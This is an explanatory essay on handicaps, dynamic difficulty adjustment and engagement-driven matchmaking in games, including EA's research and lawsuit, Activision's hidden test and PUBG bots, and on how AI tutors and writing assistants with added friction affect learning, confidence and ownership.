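Ben: 95 − 19 = 76

Ana still wins, but by 2 strokes instead of 19. If Ben matches his best rounds and takes 91, he finishes on 72 and beats her. Because the system uses only the best rounds, Ben has to play well by his own standards to win, which makes it easier for Ana to accept losing to him.

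The rule also makes it harder to cheat by sandbagging, which means playing badly on purpose to get a bigger handicap. Ben would have to spoil at least 13 of his 20 rounds before a spoiled one counted toward his average, though spoiling fewer would still help him a little by removing some of his good rounds. *How Does Sandbagging Manifest in Esports FPS Aiming?* (Ikeda, Sako and colleagues, 2026) examines the same behaviour in how players aim in shooting games.

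In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid to surround territory. Below expert level, a lower amateur rank number means a stronger player. The usual handicap is one stone for each rank of difference. If Ana has rank 1 and Ben rank 5, he puts four black stones on marked points near the corners before she makes her first move. After that they play by the normal rules. If Ben improves to rank 3, he gets only two stones. The smaller handicap shows him how much progress he has made, unlike a program that quietly strengthens the enemies.

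The table compares these handicaps with two from video games, using most of the choices that Gonçalves and colleagues describe.

| | Golf | Go | Blue shell | Hidden aim assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The handicap system | The players, using their ranks | The game hands it out and the player uses it | The game |
| When it takes effect | When the players add up the scores | Before the first move | During the race | During the match |
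| What it changes | The final score | The starting position | The leader's speed | The weaker player's aim |
| What it is based on | Past rounds | Ranks | Position in the race | Estimated skill or current score |
| Whether both players know | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Do openness, a fixed rule and prior agreement explain it?

Golf and Go suggest that competitors accept help if both sides know about it, a fixed rule determines its size, and they agree to it before they start. Ana can then decide whether to play on those terms, and if she loses, she knows exactly what help Ben received. Hidden aim assistance meets none of these conditions.

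Fighting games are the most awkward case for this explanation. Many of them let players give one side an advantage, such as more starting health. The setting is visible and fixed, and both players have to agree to it. Yet *"Handicaps", "Balanced Difficulty" and the one-player perspective*, an essay on the game designer Keith Burgun's website, reports that its writer has never met anyone willing to use it, even when it would have made the game better for both players. Players say that it is unfair or feels cheap, whereas the essay notes that Go players find handicap stones completely natural. This is one person's experience, but it conflicts with the explanation, which predicts that fighting-game players would accept the setting as readily as Go players accept stones.

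Perhaps people object to handicaps that change the actions they have practised. A comment on *Handicapping competitive games* makes this point about *Overwatch*, a team shooting game. Players could agree to let the weaker team do 150 percent of normal damage, or make the stronger team wait longer before using its special abilities again, but these options aren't popular. Good players know by instinct whether they can survive a certain shot, and changing the numbers makes their instincts wrong. They do enjoy matches between six weak players and three very strong ones, where every shot does its usual damage.

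Gordon and colleagues sort handicaps in a similar way, by whether each player still plays the normal game. In golf both players do, because the handicap changes only the score. None of the 27 handicaps in the ten video game experiments they reviewed worked this way. In 18 of them neither player had normal conditions, in 8 only the stronger player did, and in 1 only the weaker player did.

But this can't be the whole explanation either. Four extra stones greatly change the opening of a Go game, and the stronger player has to learn different tactics to overcome them. In a fighting game, a character with extra health still punches as hard as usual. By this standard, competitors should accept the extra health at least as readily as the stones.

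A better guess is that golfers and Go players accept handicaps because they don't have to ask for them. Their handicaps follow from a number they already have and are trying to improve. Ben's rank already shows that he is the weaker player, so he admits nothing new when he takes four stones. In a fighting game with no such custom, someone has to suggest the extra health, which means telling a friend either "you are worse than me" or "I can't beat you otherwise". Players surveyed by Baldwin and colleagues had the same worry about choosing help. An experiment could test this by giving fighting-game players ranks that automatically determine their starting health and seeing whether more of them accept the handicap.

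The card game also suggests that openness and fixed rules are not a complete explanation, because losers called the game unfair even though players knew the rules. But that game helped whoever was already ahead, while a handicap does the opposite. People seem to care about a rule's purpose as well as whether they were told about it.

There is some evidence that agreement in advance isn't always necessary. Players of *Mario Kart* agree to the blue shell only by choosing to play a game that contains it. In the experiment by Sako and colleagues, players rated matches with hidden aim assistance about as highly as those with disclosed assistance. But people can't resent help they don't know about, so these ratings are weak evidence of how they would react if they found out after losing a tournament.

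Gordon and colleagues report that a well-calibrated handicap may keep players more engaged if it stays fixed throughout the match than if it changes with the score. If help grows whenever a player falls behind, the leader has less reason to build a lead, and the player behind has less reason to hurry.

When a person plays against an AI, there is no human opponent to object to the help she gets, but she may still wonder whether she earned the win. An AI that helps people compete with each other has to deal with both problems. Suppose a parent and a child ask an AI to run a quiz. It could secretly give the child easier questions, but then neither of them would know what the score meant. It could instead ask them both the same questions and give the child a head start of a few points based on their earlier quizzes, like a handicap in golf. The child would see her head start shrink as she improved,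 and the parent would have no reason to lose on purpose.

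## What happens when a company manages the competition for its own ends?

When a parent gives a child a head start in a quiz, both want a good game. A company that runs an online game may want that too, but it also wants people to keep playing and spend money. Software that adjusts the difficulty can serve any of these aims.

Suppose a player fails the same puzzle five times, and on the sixth try the pieces fall unusually well. She can't tell why from the pieces alone. The company may have designed the game to help players who seem frustrated, or those it predicts are about to stop playing for the week. Or she may be close to a point where players can pay to continue, and the company has learned that people who have just made progress are more likely to pay.

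Keeping records wouldn't help a player much. If matchmaking software quietly lowered her chance of winning from 50 percent to 45, she would need to record about 780 matches to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. She would also have to know that her chance would otherwise have been 50 percent, and she still wouldn't know why the company had changed it.

### Difficulty that keeps people playing

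Researchers at the game company Electronic Arts (EA) published two papers in 2017 that state what their software maximizes. In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, the software maximizes the time a player stays in the game. The researchers treated a game as a map of the situations a player can be in, such as her third try at level 12. From each situation, she has some probability of moving on, trying again or giving up. The program adjusts the difficulty to change these probabilities and make her expected stay as long as possible.

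A simple example shows where this can lead. Suppose a player who fails a level gives up the game 10 percent of the time and otherwise tries again. If she passes, she will play V more rounds on average. When her chance of passing on each try is p, the expected number of rounds from now on is

(1 + pV) / (0.1 + 0.9p)

| Chance of passing each try | Rounds if this is the last level | Rounds if passing leads to 50 more |
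|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 31.6 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 47.3 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 50.5 |

When much of the game remains, the program should make the level easy so that the player doesn't give up before she reaches the rest. It should make the last level hard, because a player who passes it has nothing left to play. Easy becomes the better choice once passing leads to more than nine further rounds. The calculation includes her enjoyment only as it affects her chance of giving up.

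EA used the researchers' system in several games. Engagement rose by 9 percent in the best case, which may not be typical, and the effect on income was neutral.

Another company did earn more this way. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyses the company's experiment with a free puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush Saga*. The game sells items that make a puzzle easier. Every 20 levels, starting at level 40, players also reach a "gate" and must wait five days or pay about a dollar to continue.

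The experiment covered about 330,000 players who had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. For a random 42 percent of them, the program made pieces of the same color more likely to appear together, which makes a puzzle easier. It gave more help to those who had played less. The players given easier puzzles bought less per round because they needed less help, but they played more and came back more often, and their total spending rose.

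The program did not adjust for skill. An expert returning from a two-week holiday got easier puzzles, while a beginner who struggled every day did not. The expert might well have thought that the rest, rather than the easier puzzles, had improved her results.

Ascarza and colleagues found that players were more likely to spend money on the harder levels of a puzzle game, but also more likely to leave the game there. A company that cared only about income would therefore make the puzzles harder if it measured income per round, but easier if it measured income per player. Making them easier was also kinder to the players in this game, though the data cover only play and purchases, so they don't show whether anyone enjoyed the easier puzzles more.

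### The best match and the fairest match

Matchmaking software usually looks for opponents of equal skill, using a rating such as Elo. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, EA's other paper of that year, proposed choosing opponents so that as few people as possible stop playing. Their program considers everyone who is waiting for a match and picks the set of pairs that minimizes

the sum, over all pairs (i, j), of c(i, j) + c(j, i)

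Here c(i, j) is the probability that player i stops playing for some period after a match against player j. The program estimates it by predicting how likely each result is and how likely player i is to stop playing after that result.

The risk depends on more than the latest match. In one popular EA game, these shares of players did not play again within seven days:

| Last three results, oldest first | Stopped playing |
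|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | About 2.65% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose four players are waiting to be matched. Ana and Cara are strong and have each just lost twice, while Ben and Dan are weaker and have each just won twice. The fair choice is to match Ana with Cara and Ben with Dan. If neither game is a draw, each of the four rows in the table will describe one of the players, whoever wins. Their risks of leaving add up to 16.35 percent, so in a hundred such groups about 16 of the 400 players would leave.

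The software could instead pair Ana with Ben and Cara with Dan. If the strong player wins 90 percent of the time, the total falls to 15.35 percent, and about 15 players would leave. The software therefore chooses the two mismatches. Ben's risk of leaving rises from 4.3 to 4.8 percent, but Ana's falls from 3.9 to 2.9, and the software counts only the total. Ben notices only that he met someone too good for him after two wins, which can also happen with ordinary matchmaking because winning raises his rating.

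The example assumes that losing makes people leave. The table doesn't prove this, since tired players may both lose more and stop sooner.

Chen and colleagues tested their method in a simulation built from records of 36.9 million matches. With 200 to 500 players waiting, it kept an average of 0.7 percent more of them per round than equal-skill matchmaking did. But the simulation favored the method, because it used the same predictions to choose the pairs and to decide who left. Even so, with 100 players waiting, the method kept slightly fewer than equal-skill matchmaking. Chen and colleagues suggest that chance played a part, although the difference was statistically significant by their own test.

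They also calculate that a gain of 0.7 percent per round would grow to 15 percent over twenty rounds. But about half of the simulated players left after each round, and at that rate only about two in a million would remain after twenty.

INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* describes a more recent model that accounts for how each match affects what players do next. The researchers argue that equal matches guarantee many players as many losses as wins, and that even a short losing streak can drive people away. They think better matchmaking could keep more people playing without sacrificing overall balance. Chen and colleagues' method has no safeguard for that balance, and they note that a company could set it to maximize spending instead.

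### The lawsuit over EA's sports games

Some players believed EA was already doing something like this to them. In *Zajonc et al. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2020), three Californians sued the company over its *FIFA*, *Madden NFL* and *NHL* games. Their complaint centered on Ultimate Team, a mode in which people build a team from cards representing real athletes. Each card has a rating on a 99-point scale, and EA sells packs of random cards for real money.

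The plaintiffs alleged that EA secretly adjusted the difficulty of matches, so that a footballer rated 90 sometimes played like a worse one. They said people would then blame their teams and buy more packs. They also argued that everyone who bought the games had overpaid, because a sports simulation is worth less if software influences who wins.

The plaintiffs relied heavily on an EA patent for DDA, which describes adjustments "undetectable by a user" that are meant to make people play longer. But a patent is only evidence that a company has thought of a method and doesn't establish which games use it. The plaintiffs also described virtual players who missed passes or ran too slowly, both of which can happen in any football game.

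PocketGamer.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped* reports that the plaintiffs voluntarily dismissed their case on February 11, 2021. EA's *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* says the company had given them detailed technical information and access to its engineers. EA said it had never put the patented technology in *FIFA*, *Madden* or *NHL* and never would, and that it would not use DDA to give anyone an advantage in its online multiplayer modes.

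No court decided who was right, and the public can't check the technical information. Still, the plaintiffs' lawyers had a strong incentive to find hidden adjustment, so it counts in EA's favor that they gave up after seeing the evidence. The denial is also consistent with the 2017 paper on difficulty, because EA never said that none of its games used DDA. The players were right that EA used such software in some games, but apparently wrong about which ones.

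Someone could come to believe in the scheme even if no adjustment took place. A player who wins 60 percent of her matches should expect about four losing streaks of three or more in every hundred matches. If she has just paid for a better striker, three losses in a row look suspicious. Players of *Don't Starve* attributed random events to an AI after researchers falsely told them the game had one, and people who have read about the patent may attribute chance losses to the scheme in the same way.

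### Call of Duty's secret test

Activision, which publishes the shooter series *Call of Duty*, has defended its matchmaking with an experiment. In *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024), the company says that skill is only one factor in how it puts matches together and that the quality of players' connections matters most.

Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024) reports that in early 2024 Activision ran a test in *Modern Warfare 3*, without telling players, in which matchmaking gave less weight to skill for half of the North American players. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking*, 90 percent of them then returned at a lower rate, and people quit matches 80 percent more often. PC Gamer's *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of Call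 of Duty players* adds that the change had less effect on the most skilled tenth.

These are the company's own figures, and they measure whether people keep playing, which is what the company wants. But people who leave in the middle of a match probably aren't enjoying it, so the company and most of its players seem to want the same thing here. Activision's *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) also rejects the idea that weak players benefit from facing strong ones. It says better opponents may help them improve, but the company's tests found that badly outclassed players quit matches or stop playing.

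The best players have a different interest. They would win more than half their matches if the software matched players less closely by skill, but only because weaker players would lose more often. So even full disclosure of how the software works wouldn't end this dispute, because the players disagree about whom it should favor.

Activision's test also doesn't fit well with Chen and colleagues' simulation, where random opponents kept about as many people playing as equally skilled ones did. A test on real players is better evidence than a simulation, though the results may differ because the games do. Activision's test didn't measure whether matchmaking can make people spend more, so it neither supports nor refutes the suspicion that it does.

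### Opponents who might be bots

A company can also manage a competition by adding competitors. In *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, dozens of people fight on one map, and the last person or team alive wins. By 2020 experienced players had become so good that beginners often died almost as soon as they landed. The developers added bots, which are opponents controlled by software, and said so publicly.

TimesLIVE's *PUBG bots are meant to make the game more welcoming to new* (2020) reported that players would meet fewer bots as they got better. GamesRadar's *PUBG adds bots to help new players not just die immediately* (2020) added that the next version of the competitive Ranked mode would have no bots. Players therefore knew that some opponents might be bots, but during a match they usually couldn't tell which.

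*Interlopers or Catalysts?*, by Zhechao Yang (George Mason University), Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu (both University of Florida), examined what happened next. People spent about 50 percent more time in the game after they had met the bots, and team play with friends rose by about 28 percent. The University of Florida publicized the study in July 2026 in *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends*.

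They followed 3,798 players of the PC version from December 2019 to August 2020. The researchers looked at how much each person's play changed after she first met bots, and compared this with the change over the same weeks among people who played only against humans. George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) gives the results in more detail:

| Per week | Increase |
|---|---|
| Time played | 49.3% |
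| Games played | 16.7% |
| Time played with friends | 27.7% |
| Games played with friends | 8.8% |

The increases look much smaller in minutes and games than in percentages. The online appendices to *Interlopers or Catalysts?* report increases of about 2.5 minutes and a quarter of a game per player per week, averaged over all weeks, including those in which people didn't play. Those weeks also make the percentages unstable. When the researchers used a statistical method better suited to so many zeros, the increase in games was 78.1 percent instead of 16.7, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

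The bigger problem is that players weren't randomly assigned to meet bots. A player can first meet a bot only in a week when she plays, so some of the games attributed to bots may be ones she would have played anyway. One result in the appendices looks like a sign of this. The share of games that people played with friends rose by about 33 percentage points in the week they first met bots, but was only 8 to 11 points higher over the next eight weeks. Yang and her co-authors compared similar players with each other and found that past play did not consistently predict who would meet bots. These checks help, but they can't rule out that some people met bots because they were about to play more.

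The researchers think the bots worked by giving players confidence. Beginners won more fights, took this as a sign that they were improving, and felt able to contribute to a team. Yang says a win may feel less valuable if the opponent is obviously artificial.

If this explanation is right, the bots' anonymity matters, because some of the confidence may have been unearned. The university's news release describes the bots as a little worse than the average human. But they shot their victims from an average of only 2.7 metres away, and 92.5 percent of the people in the study averaged a longer distance. The researchers also take it as a sign of better performance when players eliminated more opponents, although weaker opponents would produce such a rise even if nobody had improved.

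After a match, *PUBG* players could check the records to see which of the opponents they had beaten were bots. Those who wanted only human opponents could choose modes without bots.

In a game without such records, she would have to judge from the bots' behaviour, which may not reveal that they are bots. Smeddinck's *User perceptions of player substitution with Deep Player Behavior Models* describes a study of bots that take over for people who lose their connection. Players of the online action game *Korona:Nemesis* couldn't tell bots that had learned from human play apart from the people they replaced, but they did spot bots that followed simpler rules.

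### AI products measured by use

Chen and colleagues suggest that their method could also match people for one-on-one tutoring online. An AI tutor wouldn't need to match anyone, but its builders could still judge it by whether pupils come back. A tutor judged that way would give an easy question to a pupil who had got two wrong and seemed about to leave. A good teacher might do the same in that lesson, so the difference would show only later, in how much the pupil had learned. Yang also hopes her findings will be applied to education, but with questions that start at the beginner's level and become harder over time.

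The comparison with games has weaknesses. None of these studies tested an AI tutor or assistant, so they show only that such tuning is possible and sometimes profitable. People who use AI for work can also check its results in a way that players can't. If an assistant takes an afternoon to complete a spreadsheet that a rival finishes in five minutes, a user can notice and switch.

Longer use isn't always good for the company either. It pays for the computing power behind every answer, so if customers pay a fixed monthly fee, the company would rather solve a problem in one message than in ten. It still wants them to renew, which gives it a reason both to be useful and to make them dependent. A free product that earns money from advertising is closer to the puzzle game, because people see more advertisements the longer they use it.

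Matchmaking also differs from most AI products in that somebody has to lose. Chen and colleagues' program can cheer Ana up only by giving Ben a match he will probably lose. An AI tutor can help one pupil without making another do worse, so there is no similar reason to sacrifice one user for the sake of the total.

The comparison is strongest for products whose users can't easily judge the result, such as tutors and AI companions. It would help if the companies that make them published what their software maximizes and let outsiders check, much as EA let the plaintiffs question its engineers. A parent choosing a maths tutor would learn more from knowing that its builders judge it by how well pupils do on tests without its help than from watching ten lessons.

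## Do people become more skilled when a game or an AI controls how much help they get?

Suppose a pupil practises equations with an AI tutor and gets nine out of ten right. On a test without the tutor, she gets six out of ten, although she expected eight. Her performance with help, her skill without it and her confidence are three different outcomes, and a tutor can improve one while making another worse.

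Even the six correct answers don't show whether the tutor helped her. If similar pupils who practised alone get seven right, she learned less than they did, however well she did in practice, but if they get five, she learned more. To measure the effect on skill, researchers need a comparison group that practised without help and a test that everyone takes without help. Some of the newest experiments on AI lack one of these.

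### Skill after the help stops

Whether help harms learning probably depends on how much it leaves for the learner to do. Aim assistance in shooting games is a clear example, because some kinds leave nearly all of the aiming to the player and others leave almost none. Kostic, Kisic and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Assistance in Video Games*, compare the different kinds using Fitts's law, a model of how long people take to point at something. In its original form, the law measures the difficulty of a movement as

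difficulty = log₂(2A / W)

where A is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. For a target 40 pixels wide and 640 pixels away, the difficulty is log₂(32), or 5. If the game also counts near misses, so that the target is in effect 80 pixels wide, the difficulty falls to 4. The player still has to move the crosshair almost all the way herself. With target lock, by contrast, she presses a button and the crosshair jumps to the nearest target. That leaves her almost no distance to cover, and almost nothing to practise.

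*Does Helping Hurt?* (Gutwin, Vicencio-Moreira and Mandryk, 2016) compared shooting-game players who had aim assistance with players who had none. According to Kostic and colleagues, the assistance significantly improved players' performance and how competent they felt. After the researchers removed it, the two groups' gains in performance did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that the help had stopped anyone from learning to aim.

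A difference that isn't significant can still exist, and Kostic and colleagues limit their reassuring conclusion to the conditions of this experiment. Research on movement also gives a reason to expect harm. Its "guidance hypothesis" holds that people can come to depend on guidance during practice and do worse once it stops. When people trained on an unfamiliar mouse movement, those with constant assistance did better during practice than those with none, but did worst of all on a test without it. Perhaps the players in the shooting game avoided this because they were still aiming for themselves.

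A chatbot that answers a maths question is more like target lock. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested the effects of AI help on nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127 percent higher. All then took an exam without AI. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, while the hint-giving version largely avoided this harm.

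*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that careful safeguards can preserve the benefit of AI and reduce the damage. But most of the benefit was in practice scores, which the tutor more than doubled without making pupils clearly better at maths on their own. A school that looked only at practice scores would have greatly overestimated the tutor's benefit. Current models make far fewer mistakes in maths than GPT-4 did, so copying from them should raise practice scores even further, but there is no reason to think it would teach pupils more.

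AI that does the work can still improve skill in some cases. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned some people to practise writing with an AI tool. These people improved more on a writing test a day later, although members of the public had predicted the opposite. The tool showed them good examples. They put in less effort while practising, but they later wrote better cover letters without help and also did better than people who had personal feedback from human editors.

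The difference in tasks may explain why the ordinary chatbot harmed the maths pupils and the writing tool helped its users. A finished cover letter shows a reader how to open, what to leave out and how long to make it, all of which she can use in her next letter. The numerical answer to an equation doesn't show a pupil how to solve another one. A worked solution would be more like the letter, if the pupil read it instead of copying the last line.

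### Confidence

A game that adjusts its difficulty makes it hard for players to know how good they are. In the enemy-health example, the game steers everyone toward winning 60 percent of the time. A weak player with a skill of 75 meets enemies with 50 health, and an expert with a skill of 300 meets enemies with 200 health. Against ordinary enemies with 100 health, the weak player would win only 43 percent of the time and the expert 75 percent. If both judge themselves by their results, the weak player will overrate herself and the expert will underrate herself.

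Constant and Levieux (2019) measured players' confidence by having them bet on their own success in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Impact on Players' Confidence*. They used three games, which tested logic, movement and perception, and either adapted the difficulty to the player or chose it at random. DDA could make players greatly overestimate their chances of success. This goes further than the enemy-health example because the players misjudged the adjusted game they were playing, not a harder one they had never played.

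Overconfidence may be part of what makes an adaptive game pleasant, and it does little harm there. But a pupil who overestimates how good she is at maths may stop revising too early, and someone who uses AI at work may believe she can still spot mistakes in its output when she no longer can.

Help that people can see may have the opposite effect. *The Unintended Negative Consequences of Help in Childhood*, a review of research on children, reports that receiving help can make them feel incompetent. Some players of competitive games also thought less of themselves when they knew the game was helping them. So a tutor could leave one pupil overconfident and another underconfident, even though both had learned the same amount. It could correct both by occasionally setting a problem without hints and telling the pupil beforehand that she will be solving it on her own.

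People also misjudge how much an AI helps them. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) found that people wrote better documents when an AI writing assistant made them plan first, but rated the assistant as less helpful. A company that relied on users' ratings would probably remove the planning step.

### Thinking before the AI writes

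Both this planning step and the maths tutor's hints are forms of productive friction. A designer who adds friction has to decide what ends it. The simplest option is a delay, but a user can wait it out without thinking about the task. Su and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tried to make people earn the AI's help instead.

Researchers asked 398 people to write at least 200 words about the four-day working week, based on summaries of four sources. The AI assistant had two modes. The guiding mode used a teaching prompt like the one in Gemini's Guided Learning to help people develop their own ideas, while the writing mode would write text for them. People with an ordinary chatbot had the writing mode from the start. People with earned access started in the guiding mode and unlocked the writing mode once their essay stated a position and gave at least one argument for it. A language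 model checked whether the essay had done both, and a progress circle showed people how close they were to unlocking the writing mode.

Those with delayed access also began in the guiding mode. Each was matched with a person who had earned access and was due to get the writing mode after the same length of time as that person, regardless of how much they themselves had written. Another group had no AI.

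Afterwards, everyone judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources, this time without AI help. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or contained a conclusion that it didn't support.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Earned access | Delayed access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 98 | 107 | 94 |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
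| Prompts sent to the AI | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |

People with earned access wrote for almost five minutes longer than those with the ordinary chatbot and copied much less of their essay from the AI. They said they had worked harder, but they didn't report significantly more frustration or disruption.

The delay by itself did not get most people to write a position and an argument. Of the 60 people with delayed access who received the writing mode before submitting their essays, only 22 had done so when it arrived, and 16 had written nothing. Yet people with delayed access spent as long on their essays as people with earned access, and copied about the same share from the AI. Both groups began in the guiding mode, so that mode may explain these results better than waiting for access or earning it.

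People with earned access sent more prompts than people with delayed access, and they judged the passages about three minutes faster. But Su and colleagues recruited the delayed-access group separately, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A timer fault also stopped 14 people from getting the writing mode when they should have. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that making people earn help works better than making them wait.

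DDA usually gives more help to players who are struggling, but earned access offered the assistant's most powerful help to people who had already made progress. Nine of the 107 people with earned access never unlocked the writing mode, though they could still use the guiding mode. People who can't think of an argument may be the ones who most need to see an example.

Kewenig and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, added friction by asking people questions about their task. They had 297 people write two workplace documents with an AI assistant. One was a proposal on a four-day week for city employees, and the other was a plan for introducing hybrid work at a large company. For the first document, about half of the people had to complete two extra panels before the AI wrote a draft. The first panel asked what they wanted to say, to whom and with what result. The second offered ways to break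 the task into parts, which the AI generated to suit the request. The researchers call these panels metacognitive scaffolds, meaning temporary support for planning and checking one's own thinking. For the second document, everyone still had the AI, but nobody had the panels.

People with the panels spent an average of 27.8 minutes on the first document, compared with 16.4 minutes for people without them. They also reported a heavier mental load and felt less in control.

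### What people gained from the effort

Su and colleagues suggest that people with earned access judged the passages faster because they had thought about the sources early on, while users of the ordinary chatbot had put that thinking off. This is hard to accept because the group without AI had done all their own thinking, yet they took 21 minutes to judge the passages, only about a minute less than users of the ordinary chatbot.

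Another possibility is that people had a rough idea of how long they were willing to work for their $30. The average total time was between 44 and 48 minutes in every group, so those who had written for longer may have hurried through the passages. This doesn't explain everything, because people with delayed access wrote for just as long and hurried less.

Despite the difference in speed, overall accuracy was between 62 and 66 percent in every group, with no significant differences. When people noticed a flaw, those with earned access named its type correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for users of the ordinary chatbot. But of all the flaws, including those people missed, the earned-access group found and correctly named 44 percent and the chatbot group 38 percent, which wasn't a significant difference. Su and colleagues didn't test whether anyone had become a better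 writer.

The planning panels slightly improved both documents that people wrote. An AI judge scored each document from 1 to 4 on seven qualities. People who had the panels scored 0.09 points higher on the first document and 0.07 points higher on the second, which they wrote without the panels. Both gains were between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation. Human raters, who read 107 of the documents, found a much larger advantage of about 0.44 points in both tasks, but they saw the original formatting, and people with the panels had used more headings. Layout had also affected the AI judge's scores at first, so the researchers removed the formatting before the final scoring.

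Since everyone had the AI for the second document, the gain may reflect skill at directing an AI rather than skill at writing. Directing an AI can be a useful skill, especially for someone who will always have one at work, but the gain is weak evidence of how well that person could write without one, such as in an exam.

The panels may also have helped people remember their work. Three days later, 65 percent of those who had used the panels could say what their first document had been about, compared with 46 percent of those with the ordinary assistant. For the second document, the figures were 54 and 38 percent. Only 159 participants answered this follow-up, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. Naming the topic is also an easy test, and the more striking result is that over half of the people with the ordinary assistant failed it for each document.

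Friction can also change how much people feel that a text is theirs. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people each wrote eight answers of 50 to 80 words: one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI and six with chatbots that were awkward in different ways. After each answer, they rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 5.

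| Chatbot | What was different | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | The user had to hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.00 |
| User Echo | The user drafted her own reply before the chatbot gave one | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | The reply disappeared after 15 seconds until the user unlocked it again | 3.21 |
| Less is More | The chatbot gave only one sentence at a time | 3.38 |
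| Think Multiplier | The user wrote at least 20 words and got back about half as many as she wrote | 3.92 |
| Elenchus | The chatbot replied only with questions | 4.25 |
| None | The person wrote alone | 4.71 |

All six awkward chatbots increased people's sense of ownership, but writing without AI produced the strongest sense of ownership and was faster, on average, than using any of them. Chen and Gero did not grade the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the frictions had other benefits that justified the extra time.

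At the end of the session, people tried to write down from memory what they had written earlier. On a scale where 1 means perfect recall, they averaged 0.88 for the text they had written alone and 0.38 for the text from the ordinary chatbot. Elenchus raised recall by 0.40, more than any other friction. User Echo, which made people contribute an idea but then gave them finished prose to copy, was the only one that didn't improve recall significantly. Remembering a paragraph for less than an hour suggests that people paid attention, but it doesn't show that they can write a better one.

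The most direct evidence that friction builds skill comes from an experiment that Kewenig and colleagues cite. Students who had to come up with their own ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first, but they showed the most improvement on a later task without the model. A company that tested such a feature only while people were using it would have concluded that it didn't work.

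### Getting round the restrictions

Friction works only if people do the thinking it is meant to cause, and some avoid it. Think Multiplier's 20-word minimum was supposed to make users explain what they wanted. Chen and Gero had already added a check that blocked some repeated text, but two participants still met the minimum without having to explain anything. One added long strings of single letters to ordinary requests, and the other pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts.

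Other people changed how they worked, which is harder to judge. When replies kept disappearing, some asked for shorter ones that they could remember. One person gave up on the chatbot and wrote the answer unaided. Giving up is a success if the aim was to make people rely on AI less, but a failure if it was to help them use AI well.

Many participants in the experiment with planning panels gave the AI the task in the researchers' own words. Kewenig and colleagues found that 119 of the 297 participants, while working on the second document, sent at least one prompt that reproduced at least half of the task description or of its short reminder. The share was 37 percent among those who had used the panels for the first document and 44 percent among the others, a gap that chance could explain. Copying was common even though the researchers had offered a bonus for each of the best documents.

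Kewenig and colleagues gave a prompting score of zero to everyone who copied the task's wording, whatever else they wrote. But a careful user might paste the task as background and then add a page of instructions, so 119 is better read as an upper limit on how many of these users handed over the task without adding anything.

The zeros also affect the main result on prompting. People who had used the panels averaged 14.4 out of 39 for the clarity and structure of their prompts, and the others averaged 11.1. Among people who hadn't copied the task, the averages work out at about 22.8 and 19.7. Roughly half of the overall difference comes from the panel users copying the task less often, which may have been luck.

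Su and colleagues disabled copying and pasting between their website and other windows, so people couldn't easily get around the restriction by bringing in an essay from another chatbot. That was sensible, because otherwise they might have measured the effect of a different AI. But their results come from people who had little choice but to stay on the website.

### When another chatbot is one click away

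A pupil can get around an AI tutor's limits on help more easily than most players can escape a game's difficulty. If the tutor refuses to solve an equation, the pupil can get the answer from another chatbot in seconds. Someone stuck on the boulder chase in *Crash Bandicoot* could look for advice, fail until the boulder slowed down or stop playing, but she couldn't switch to an easier version of the game.

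A good tutor's benefit can be cancelled out if pupils switch to an ordinary chatbot. Suppose a tutor that gives only hints raises exam scores by 6 points for pupils who keep using it, and an ordinary chatbot lowers them by 6. If 40 percent of the class switch, the average gain is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6, or 1.2 points. If half switch, there is no average gain. A study that tested only the pupils who stayed would still show a gain of 6 points.

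The pupils who leave may also be the ones the restriction was meant for. In *Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026), six designers came up with ideas using an AI tool that sometimes hid every second word, revealed its text slowly or described an idea only as a metaphor. Four found ways to use at least some of this friction, for example by thinking of their own ideas while they waited. The two who had been keenest for AI to save them effort rejected all three kinds. One of them had copied the AI's text word for word when the tool added no friction.

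This pattern is tentative because the study had only six participants. They also all experienced the frictions in the same order, so tiredness may have made the last metaphors harder to tolerate. Kocaballi and colleagues nevertheless recommend letting users opt out, because people abandon tools when they can't turn off the friction. But the designer who copied everything would presumably be the first to opt out.

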